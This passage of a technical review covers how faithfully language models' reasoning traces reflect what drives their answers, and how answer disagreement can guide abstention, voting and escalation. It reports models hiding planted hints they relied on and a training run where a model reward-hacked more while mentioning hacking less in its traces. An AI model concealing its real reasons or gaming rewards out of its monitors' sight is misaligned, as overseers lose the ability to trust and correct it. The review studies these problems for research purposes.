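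Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones.

Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. All the hints for a question pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option. The five hints that added text switched 10,276 answers to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size had little to do with its rate of acknowledgment.

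Young also used a second method, in which keyword rules settled the clear cases and a panel of three models judged the rest.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
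| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The results of the two methods differ most for the professor's view. The keyword rules counted any trace that mentioned it, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the trace relied on it. Many models probably mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. That counts as disclosure if we only want a model to report what it saw, but not if we want it to report what it used to reach its answer.

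The wording of the hint matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, but the judging criteria also differed and the provider may have updated the model, so the rates from these studies can't be compared directly.

The test also assumes that the hint caused every switch. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, but any change to a prompt can change the answer when a model is close to choosing another option. Young's sixth hint only moved the target to position A, with no text recommending it, and the model still switched to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs. Suppose that 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row also happened by chance, and that none of those traces mentioned the hint. The rate of mentioning the hint among the remaining switches would then be about 50%,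 instead of 35.5%. This problem is worst on questions where a model's answers already vary, which are the ones that matter most here.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt required the model to select exactly one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

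A model that mentions a planted hint may still leave out other influences on its answer. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Altering the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' traces short, inserted mistakes in them or paraphrased them, and checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others.

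If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model was using that part of the trace. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The test can't distinguish these two cases, although the model is unfaithful only if it ignored the trace.

This ambiguity grows as models improve. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted errors into mathematical reasoning and had 13 models complete it. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy when the errors were in calculations, but larger models lost much less. Even the smallest models lost at most 6% when extra steps were added. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also reports that reasoning models mostly withstand changes to their traces. A model that checks its work carefully could therefore look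 as if it doesn't use its trace.

### Resampling from a chosen step

Inserting a mistake also adds text to the trace that the model might never have written. Resampling avoids this by letting the model continue from its own text, as Bigelow and colleagues did to find forking points. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to measure the importance of whole steps by comparing the distribution of final answers just before a step with that just after it.

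Resampling doesn't always remove a step, because the model may write it again in other words. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also calculated a version that keeps only the continuations whose next step has a different meaning. This version works poorly when the model nearly always writes the same step, because few continuations are left to compare.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used resampling to test whether a reader can tell which steps mattered. Let V be the chance that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from just before a step, and Q the chance if it continues from just after. The step's importance, which reinforcement learning researchers call its advantage, is

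A = Q − V

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-looking steps about a possible error in its work. The first was about the problem setup, and the chance of reaching the model's eventual answer didn't change. The second was about the coordinates of one point, which did have the wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from every step of solutions to 180 mathematics problems, mostly written by small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. They counted a step as consequential if it clearly changed the probability of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 1.8% of steps from the 1.7-billion-parameter model met this threshold. They then asked other language models to rate from the text how consequential each step was. The best model without special training did better than chance, but its score was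 one-ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise.

Training a judge on the resampling results helped, mainly with wrong solutions. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, close to the limit set by noise. In right solutions, the figure was 8% to 16%, far below the limit of 72%. The result for wrong solutions may overstate the judges' ability, because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

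These results don't show that the unimportant steps were false or unnecessary. Suppose a model is evaluating a logical expression and writes the correct value of one part in every continuation. The answer depends on that value, but the step has an advantage of zero because the model was always going to write it. To recognise a consequential step, a judge has to know what the model would otherwise have written, and the text of one trace doesn't show this. So the experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to locate a consequential step than of whether the stated reasons are honest.

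The starting probabilities also need careful interpretation. Turning reasoning on raised the share of solutions in which the right answer was likely at every step from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But the starting probability already reflects the reasoning that follows, so it would also be high for a model that reliably works out the answer in its trace. Forced answers and probes are better evidence of early commitment.

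With reasoning on, the probability of the eventual wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of wrong solutions and suddenly in 24%. With reasoning off, sudden rises were at least as common as gradual ones. This is the most relevant result for comparing conflicting paths, because it means a reasoning model's wrong path may have no single step where it went wrong.

A trace can disclose an influence and still consist mostly of argument that made no difference to the answer. Resampling can also uncover this, but the hint test misses it. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 personal anecdotes and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of the traces contained a step that clearly changed the likely answer. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of the traces contained such a step. In the rest,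 any step that mentioned the cue also made no clear difference to the likely answer.

### Unfaithful answers and uncertainty

If unfaithful traces were also uncertain ones, uncertainty scores could warn readers about them. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested this on five instruction-tuned models. For each trace, they worked out which earlier steps the final answer logically needs, then measured how much the model's prediction of the answer depended on those steps and how much on the rest. The unfaithfulness of the answer is

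U = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

where D₂ is the change in the model's prediction when the supporting steps are added to the question, and D₁ is the further change when all the other steps are added. If D₂ is 0.95 nats and D₁ is 0.05, U is 5%. A high value means that the model relied on parts of the trace that its argument doesn't use.

To validate the measure U, Liu and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model its own earlier answer, told it that an expert agreed, and instructed it not to mention this. On competition mathematics, U rose from 3.1% to 5.0%.

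Answers with higher U also had higher token entropy, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets. Some of this correlation may be built into the measure, because an answer's entropy and D₁ are both close to zero when its supporting steps make the model almost certain of it, with or without the other steps. Unfaithfulness averaged over the whole trace had little correlation with the answer's entropy (0.04 to 0.15 for the Qwen model).

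Neither version was consistently related to whether the answer was right. For the Qwen model, U tended to be slightly higher for right answers in mathematics and higher for wrong answers on questions that required linking several facts. High token entropy might be a reason to distrust the explanation, but U doesn't help detect errors. Liu and colleagues measured entropy within a single trace, so we don't know whether traces are less faithful when the paths disagree on a question.

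### When traces are more informative

Hint tests may understate how faithful traces are on hard problems. A model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning, so it doesn't need the trace to reach that answer. But if a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate results, those results have to appear in the trace in some form. Emmons and colleagues make this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), and they found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that solutions to hard AIME problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while many solutions to easier problems contained none.

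Conflicting paths are more common on hard questions, so the traces we most want to compare may be among the more faithful. But a trace can contain every necessary calculation and still omit why the model chose one method over another, and two paths may conflict because of that choice.

An incomplete explanation can also be useful if it helps us predict what the model will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes this property, called simulatability, as a special case of faithfulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured it for 18 models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT, Claude and Gemini families. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once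 without. The score is

G = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

where a₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and a₁ the accuracy with it. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, so G is 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, G ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped predictors less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. The conclusion held when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

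About 6% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictor models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. Someone reading only that explanation would expect it not to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it did, so the men died in both versions.

The benefit may also depend on the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models gave predictors no advantage, and suggests the difference in tasks as a reason. Its predictors also saw the full transcript in both conditions. Mayne and colleagues' predictors started with only the question and the answer, so they may have had more to learn from an explanation.

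### Training pressure on the trace

Training can make traces less informative without changing what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61% over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

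Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and, judging by the signs in the solutions, 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked hacking by counting words in the traces would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but the evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model. Avoiding such penalties doesn't guarantee disclosure. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

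Written doubt could be vulnerable in the same way. If training penalized hesitant traces, the model could hedge less often while its answers varied as much as before.

### From measuring a disagreement to explaining it

Vote share and answer entropy depend only on the final answers, so if 12 of 20 paths answer B and 8 answer C, the paths disagree even if all 20 traces are invented. To explain the disagreement, we need to know what caused it, and the traces provide only possible explanations.

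We can test an explanation for conflicting answers by clarifying the question and sampling again. Suppose the traces suggest that the answers differ because a date in the question is ambiguous. If specifying the date makes the answers agree, while an irrelevant clarification of the same length leaves the split at about 12 to 8, the ambiguous date probably caused the conflict. If specifying the date leaves the split unchanged, the explanation based on the traces was wrong, even though we measured the disagreement correctly.

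## When a conflict should change a decision

If clarifying the question doesn't settle a conflict between paths, an operator can have the system decline to answer, draw more samples, weight the votes by confidence, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person. A signal that ranks right answers above wrong ones may help with one of these decisions and be useless for another.

Suppose a signal picks out exactly the questions that a model gets wrong, so its AUROC is 1. If the model repeats its wrong answer to each of those questions every time, more samples won't correct any of them. Escalating to a stronger model won't help if that model also gets them wrong. Declining to answer would prevent every error. AUROC measures only how well a signal finds errors, but the value of a decision also depends on the benefits and drawbacks of the next action.

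### Declining to answer

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs 4 and silence is worth 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected value of giving it is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, answering has positive expected value only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above c/(1 + c). The system should answer only then. The threshold is 0.5 when c is 1, 0.8 when c is 4, and 0.99 when c is 99.

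In this formula, p is the chance of being right, and a vote share of 0.8 doesn't establish that p is 0.8. In Ding's audit, gpt-4.1's majority answer was wrong 48% of the time when the vote share was at least 0.8. The expected value of giving those answers is 0.52 − 4 × 0.48, or −1.40 each, whereas an operator who treated the vote share as p would have expected at least to break even.

The five-sample experiment by Arana and colleagues shows how to use questions with known answers to choose a threshold. The last column applies the payoffs above to their results.

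| Rule | Prompts answered | Right, of those answered | Average value per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only if all five samples agree | 81.0% | 90.5% | 0.43 |
| Also accept four-to-one splits | 94.2% | 84.2% | 0.20 |
| Answer everything | 100% | 80.6% | 0.03 |

The second rule's average accuracy of 84.2% exceeds the required 80% only because it includes the unanimous answers, which the first rule already accepts. The four-to-one splits (a vote share of exactly 0.8) were right only about 46% of the time, so answering on one loses about 1.7 times the value of a right answer on average. An operator should therefore check the accuracy of the answers that a looser vote threshold adds, as well as the accuracy of everything it accepts. If a wrong answer lost only half of what a right one gains, the required accuracy would be one third, and the same four-to-one splits would be worth answering.

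Any other signal needs the same check. In Pandey and colleagues' tests, traces without hedges were right 96% of the time, which is above 0.8, but the figure for Gemini was 57%.

### Drawing more samples

The simplest way to save samples is to stop once the paths agree. Aggarwal and colleagues proposed adaptive stopping for majority voting in 2023. If a system plans to draw ten samples and the first six agree, it can skip the last four because they can't change the winner. Stopping earlier saves more samples but risks returning the less likely answer. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, and the system stops if the first three samples agree. It will return the less likely answer in 1.5% of those early stops, or in 23% if the split is 60% to 40%.

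Ending a vote once the sampled answers agree saves the most compute on questions where the model always gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. It doesn't correct errors that every sample repeats.

Measuring agreement also requires at least two samples. *Learning When to Sample* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that uses a single finished path to determine whether to draw more. After each sentence of the trace, the method records the probability the model assigns to each answer option, the average token entropy and the length so far. It also counts features of the wording, such as hedges, expressions of certainty and logical connectives. A small neural network uses the resulting sequence of 32 numbers per sentence to estimate the chance that the final answer is right. If the estimate is high enough, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise it samples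 up to ten paths and stops when they reach a consensus.

On four multiple-choice benchmarks, this method used 71.7% fewer tokens than always voting over ten paths, and its accuracy was 0.41 percentage points lower. Compared with sampling until consensus on every question, it used 36.6% fewer tokens and was 0.31 points less accurate. Neither loss was clearly different from zero. The network worked nearly as well with only the wording features (911 tokens per question) as with only the numerical ones (884 tokens), with the same accuracy. Using both reduced the average to 805 tokens.

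Xiong and colleagues trained the network only on medical exam questions, but they chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using 500 questions with known answers. For gpt-oss-20b, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.60 on two sets of medical questions, 0.80 on MMLU and 0.20 on mathematics problems. In mathematics, the system therefore accepted an answer even if the network gave it only a 20% chance of being right. Under the payoffs above, that would be a bad rule for deciding when to decline to answer, but it can make sense for deciding when to sample more paths if extra paths rarely correct the low-scoring answers. The low threshold may also mean that the network's estimates are too low in mathematics, which it was not trained on.

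### Switching to a different method

More samples help only if the right answer is the model's most likely one. Otherwise, the extra computation may help more in a different method.

Arana and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step whenever its five original answers disagreed. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, with 22.5% fewer tokens than using step-by-step reasoning on every prompt. Correcting every error except the 40 on which all five answers agreed would give exactly 92.3%, so checking for disagreement missed only those 40. It is harder to believe that step-by-step reasoning fixed all the others, because using it on every prompt supposedly gave 100% accuracy across all four models, including GPT-4o-mini, which had started at 60% on the multiple-choice questions. The result is better evidence about which errors disagreement can catch than about how many of them a second attempt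 would fix.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, use the same kind of trigger to start a tree search. Huang and colleagues' method adjusts the budget within a tree, while this one, called SEAG, decides whether to build a tree at all:

1. Sample ten reasoning paths and compute the entropy of their final answers.
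2. If the entropy is at or below a threshold, return the majority answer.
3. Otherwise, run a Monte Carlo tree search that merges proposed steps with the same meaning.
4. Stop the search when one answer has accumulated enough reward from the paths that reach it.

On a set of school science questions, about 67% of cases ended at the second step with Llama 3 8B. The average question took 39 seconds, compared with 76 seconds when every question went to the search.

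Lee and colleagues report that SEAG was 4.3% more accurate than an earlier tree search method, with 31% as many calls to the model. The 4.3% is a relative gain, equal to 2.9 percentage points on average over three models and two benchmarks. SEAG was also 1.6 points more accurate on average than plain voting over ten samples, but it made about six times as many calls. With 400 questions per benchmark, 1.6 points is between six and seven questions. We don't know whether voting would have been as accurate as SEAG if it had used the extra calls to draw more samples.

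Besides saving computation, the gate made SEAG more accurate in all six comparisons than searching on every question. The vote was already highly accurate on questions where the ten answers mostly agreed, and the search had an advantage mainly where the answers conflicted. SEAG still accepts a wrong answer without searching when all ten answers agree on it.

### Weighting the votes

A confidence signal could also improve the vote itself, by giving more confident paths more influence. If path i gives answer a_i with confidence c_i, the winner is the answer a with the largest total

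V(a) = Σ_i c_i 1(a_i = a)

DeepConf, the measure that Gani and colleagues applied to single steps, comes from a method of this kind. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the measure over longer stretches of a trace. One version uses the whole trace and another only the last 2,048 tokens. The method then weights each trace's vote by its confidence, sometimes after discarding the least confident traces. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of correct answers, with 512 traces per problem. HMMT, like AIME, is a school mathematics competition. The third column weights votes by confidence over the whole trace, and the fourth by confidence at the end.

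| Model and problems | Plain vote | All traces, weighted | Top 10% of traces, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting all the traces changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in each of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Keeping only the top 10% helped in eleven combinations and hurt in three, but most of the net gain came from DeepSeek-8B. The headline accuracy of 99.9% on AIME 2025 is a gain of less than one problem, since the benchmark has only 30. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, which reduces the noise from sampling traces but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

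Althoubi tested weighting more broadly in September 2026, comparing seven weighting methods with plain voting across eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. Six methods each used one signal, such as trace length or answer probability, and the seventh combined all six. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant gain after correction for the number of tests. Even before correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, while chance alone could produce up to 14.

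The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Even if the plain vote had been wrong every time they differed, switching to the weighted vote would have raised overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Weighting votes by confidence rarely changes which answer wins. If eight samples split five to three, the minority answer wins only if its votes have an average weight more than 1.67 times that of the majority votes. If they split six to two, the average weight must be more than three times as large. Confidence scores for paths on the same question seldom differ that much, and if all the samples agree, positive weights cannot change the result.

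A signal can also have a high AUROC while giving almost equal weights to every path on a question. Suppose we draw ten paths on an easy question, all correct and all with a confidence of 0.9, and ten on a hard question, four of them correct and all with a confidence of 0.5. The AUROC over the 20 paths is 0.86, because confidence separates the easy question from the hard one. But every path on the hard question has the same weight, and that is where useful weights would help the vote most. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "within-question discrimination" for the ability to separate correct paths from wrong ones on a single question. It cites evidence that scores with good overall calibration are often poor at this.

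Discarding traces can change the winner more easily than weighting them, because it sets most of the weights to zero. If 300 of 512 traces answer A and 212 answer B, modest weights won't make B win. But if we keep only the 51 most confident traces and 31 of them answer B, B wins. Discarding traces helps when the most confident ones are more often right and hurts when the model is confidently wrong.

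Althoubi's tests don't cover filtering, so they don't contradict the gains that Fu and colleagues found. With eight samples, the top 10% would be at most one path. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested an intermediate number, 128 traces per question. DeepConf-style scores again barely changed the vote, except when the method kept only the top 10% of traces. That filtering worked less well than it had with 512 traces, probably because it left about 13 votes instead of 51.

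Confidence may be more useful for deciding which traces to finish. Fu and colleagues complete 16 traces for each question and use them to set a minimum confidence. They abandon any later trace whose confidence over a 2,048-token window falls below that minimum, and they stop sampling when one answer holds a large enough share of the weighted vote. This cut token use by up to 84.7% while largely preserving accuracy.

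### When confidence points the wrong way

Weights can also do harm when the settings change, because the same signal may then need the opposite sign. Althoubi fitted a linear score that predicted correctness from six signals, including the log-probability of the answer tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the coefficient of this signal was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, so more probable answers were more likely to be right without reasoning but more likely to be wrong with it.

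A plausible explanation is that the trace already contains a conclusion by the time the model writes its answer. Without a long trace, the answer's probability still reflects some of the model's uncertainty between options, but after one, it mostly reflects how strongly the trace points to its conclusion. A wrong trace can point to its conclusion very strongly. Bahuguna's finding that the model was nearly certain of its answers in dissenting samples fits this explanation, although that model had no reasoning training.

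The coefficients describe the effect of answer probability when the other five signals, including agreement, stay the same, so they don't show that answer probability alone would rank answers worse than chance. They also come from a single fit per model, with no confidence intervals. The coefficient was negative for all four models that wrote reasoning traces and positive for three of the four that didn't. The exception was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose coefficient was negative with reasoning on (−0.379) and off (−0.080). Althoubi therefore claims a reversal only for the 8-billion-parameter model. Still, an operator who set the weights with reasoning off and then turned it on could be rewarding the wrong paths.

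### Passing the question on

Sending a question to a stronger model helps only if the first model is wrong and the stronger one is right. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested in October 2026 whether disagreement among the first model's answers can identify these cases. They measured disagreement by computing semantic entropy from ten samples per question. The first model was Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the stronger one was Gemma 3 with 12 billion.

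On 250 grade-school math problems, entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but predicted whether escalating to the large model would fix the answer with an AUROC of only 0.734. Both models were wrong on 42.8% of the problems, and the small model's samples can disagree just as much on those as on problems the large model could solve.

The signal still improved decisions. When the system escalated the 56% of questions with the highest entropy to the large model, accuracy was 52.8%. Escalating the same number at random gave 43.5%, and escalating every question gave 48.4%. The system could beat the large model because it kept some right answers to questions the large model would have gotten wrong.

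Pishehvar and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar AUROC on artificial arithmetic problems, 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another, and had considered it a success. They then scored the same problems by multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, both of which can be found with a simple text search of the question. This score had an AUROC of 0.839 and 0.830 in the two runs, so it worked about as well as taking ten samples per question.

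On the grade-school problems, the difficulty score was the number of calculation lines in the reference solution, and it reached only 0.649. Entropy did better, even though no deployed system would have the reference solution. Difficulty was close to useless for predicting whether escalation would help (0.522), because both models tend to solve the easiest problems and fail the hardest ones.

They also recommend checking how much a perfect system could gain. Such a system is right whenever either model is right, so its advantage over always using the large model is the share of questions that only the small model gets right. This share was 8.8% on the grade-school problems and 2.1% on the artificial ones. In a small preliminary test on questions about obscure facts, it was zero, and both models were wrong 72% of the time. For those questions, looking up the answer would be more useful than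 calling a bigger model.

Sampling can also cost more than it saves. Let k be the number of samples from the small model, r the share of questions escalated and γ the cost of one large-model answer relative to one small-model answer. The system is cheaper than always using the large model only if k + rγ is less than γ, or

γ > k / (1 − r)

With ten samples and 56% of questions escalated, the large model would have to cost about 23 times as much as the small one for the system to break even. Pishehvar and colleagues estimated the ratio at 12 from the models' sizes, which made their system 39% more expensive than calling the large model every time. Five samples were about as informative as ten, with an AUROC of 0.865 against 0.862. A five-sample version was 52.0% accurate and cost slightly less than always using the large model (11.6 against 12, where 1 is the cost of a small-model call).

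The large model's accuracy of 48.4% is suspiciously low for grade-school problems. In Althoubi's tests, Gemma-3-12B solved 86% of the harder MATH-500 problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, while Pishehvar and colleagues allowed only 256 tokens. If that lower limit cut off many solutions, some of the disagreement may come from unfinished solutions, and a higher limit might remove much of the system's advantage over the large model.

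Confidence can also be a poor guide to which model to use. Althoubi cites a result by Ding in which a system that chose among three models by confidence was 36% accurate, compared with 40% for always using the middle model.

The same reasoning applies to passing a question to a person. With the payoffs from earlier, suppose a reviewer is right 95% of the time and each review costs 0.25. A review is then worth 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 − 0.25, or 0.50. The system's own answer is worth more than that only if its chance of being right is above 0.9, so the threshold for answering rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the system should send everything below it for review. If a review cost more than 0.75, declining would be better than sending the question for review. The 95% has to be the reviewer's accuracy on the questions the system sends, which will probably be harder than average.

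### Checking a signal where it will be used

All of these thresholds depend on accuracies that an operator has to measure. The operator should test on real questions with known answers, using the same model, temperature, reasoning mode and token limit as the finished system. The test should also run the whole decision rule. For escalation, the operator should compare the rule with always using the small model, always using the large one and escalating at random, and include the cost of the samples in each comparison.

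A signal fitted on one task may add nothing on another. Althoubi's combination of six signals had an AUROC 0.012 higher than agreement alone when the test included the benchmark used to fit it. On the other four benchmarks, the advantage disappeared. Pishehvar and colleagues tried predicting the large model's success from its record on similar questions. The AUROC was 0.908 on artificial arithmetic, where questions that look alike are equally hard, but 0.518 on the grade-school problems.

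The way answers are extracted needs a separate check, because it can distort measured disagreement and accuracy. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Australia, almost all the samples named Canberra but added different invented details. The measured entropy was close to its maximum until they compared only the short answers. On the questions about obscure facts, a program that kept only the last sentence of each response often discarded the answer before grading. Fixing this raised the large model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28%.

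Small tests can mislead too. In a 15-question pilot by Pishehvar and colleagues, token probability predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.857, but on 96 questions the AUROC was 0.43. Repeating the test on the same 96 questions with new samples changed the AUROC of entropy by 0.037, so a smaller difference between two signals may be due to chance.

Setting a threshold takes more data than producing a rough ranking. Suppose the system must be right at least 80% of the time, and 85 of 100 accepted test answers are right. The 95% interval runs from about 78% to 92%, so the true accuracy may still be below 80%. With 340 right out of 400, the interval is about 81% to 89%. It is best to choose the threshold on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another, because the threshold that performs best on any one set does so partly by luck.

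The operator should keep checking a random sample of accepted answers after the system is in use, because reviewing only the conflicts would miss errors on which all the paths agree.
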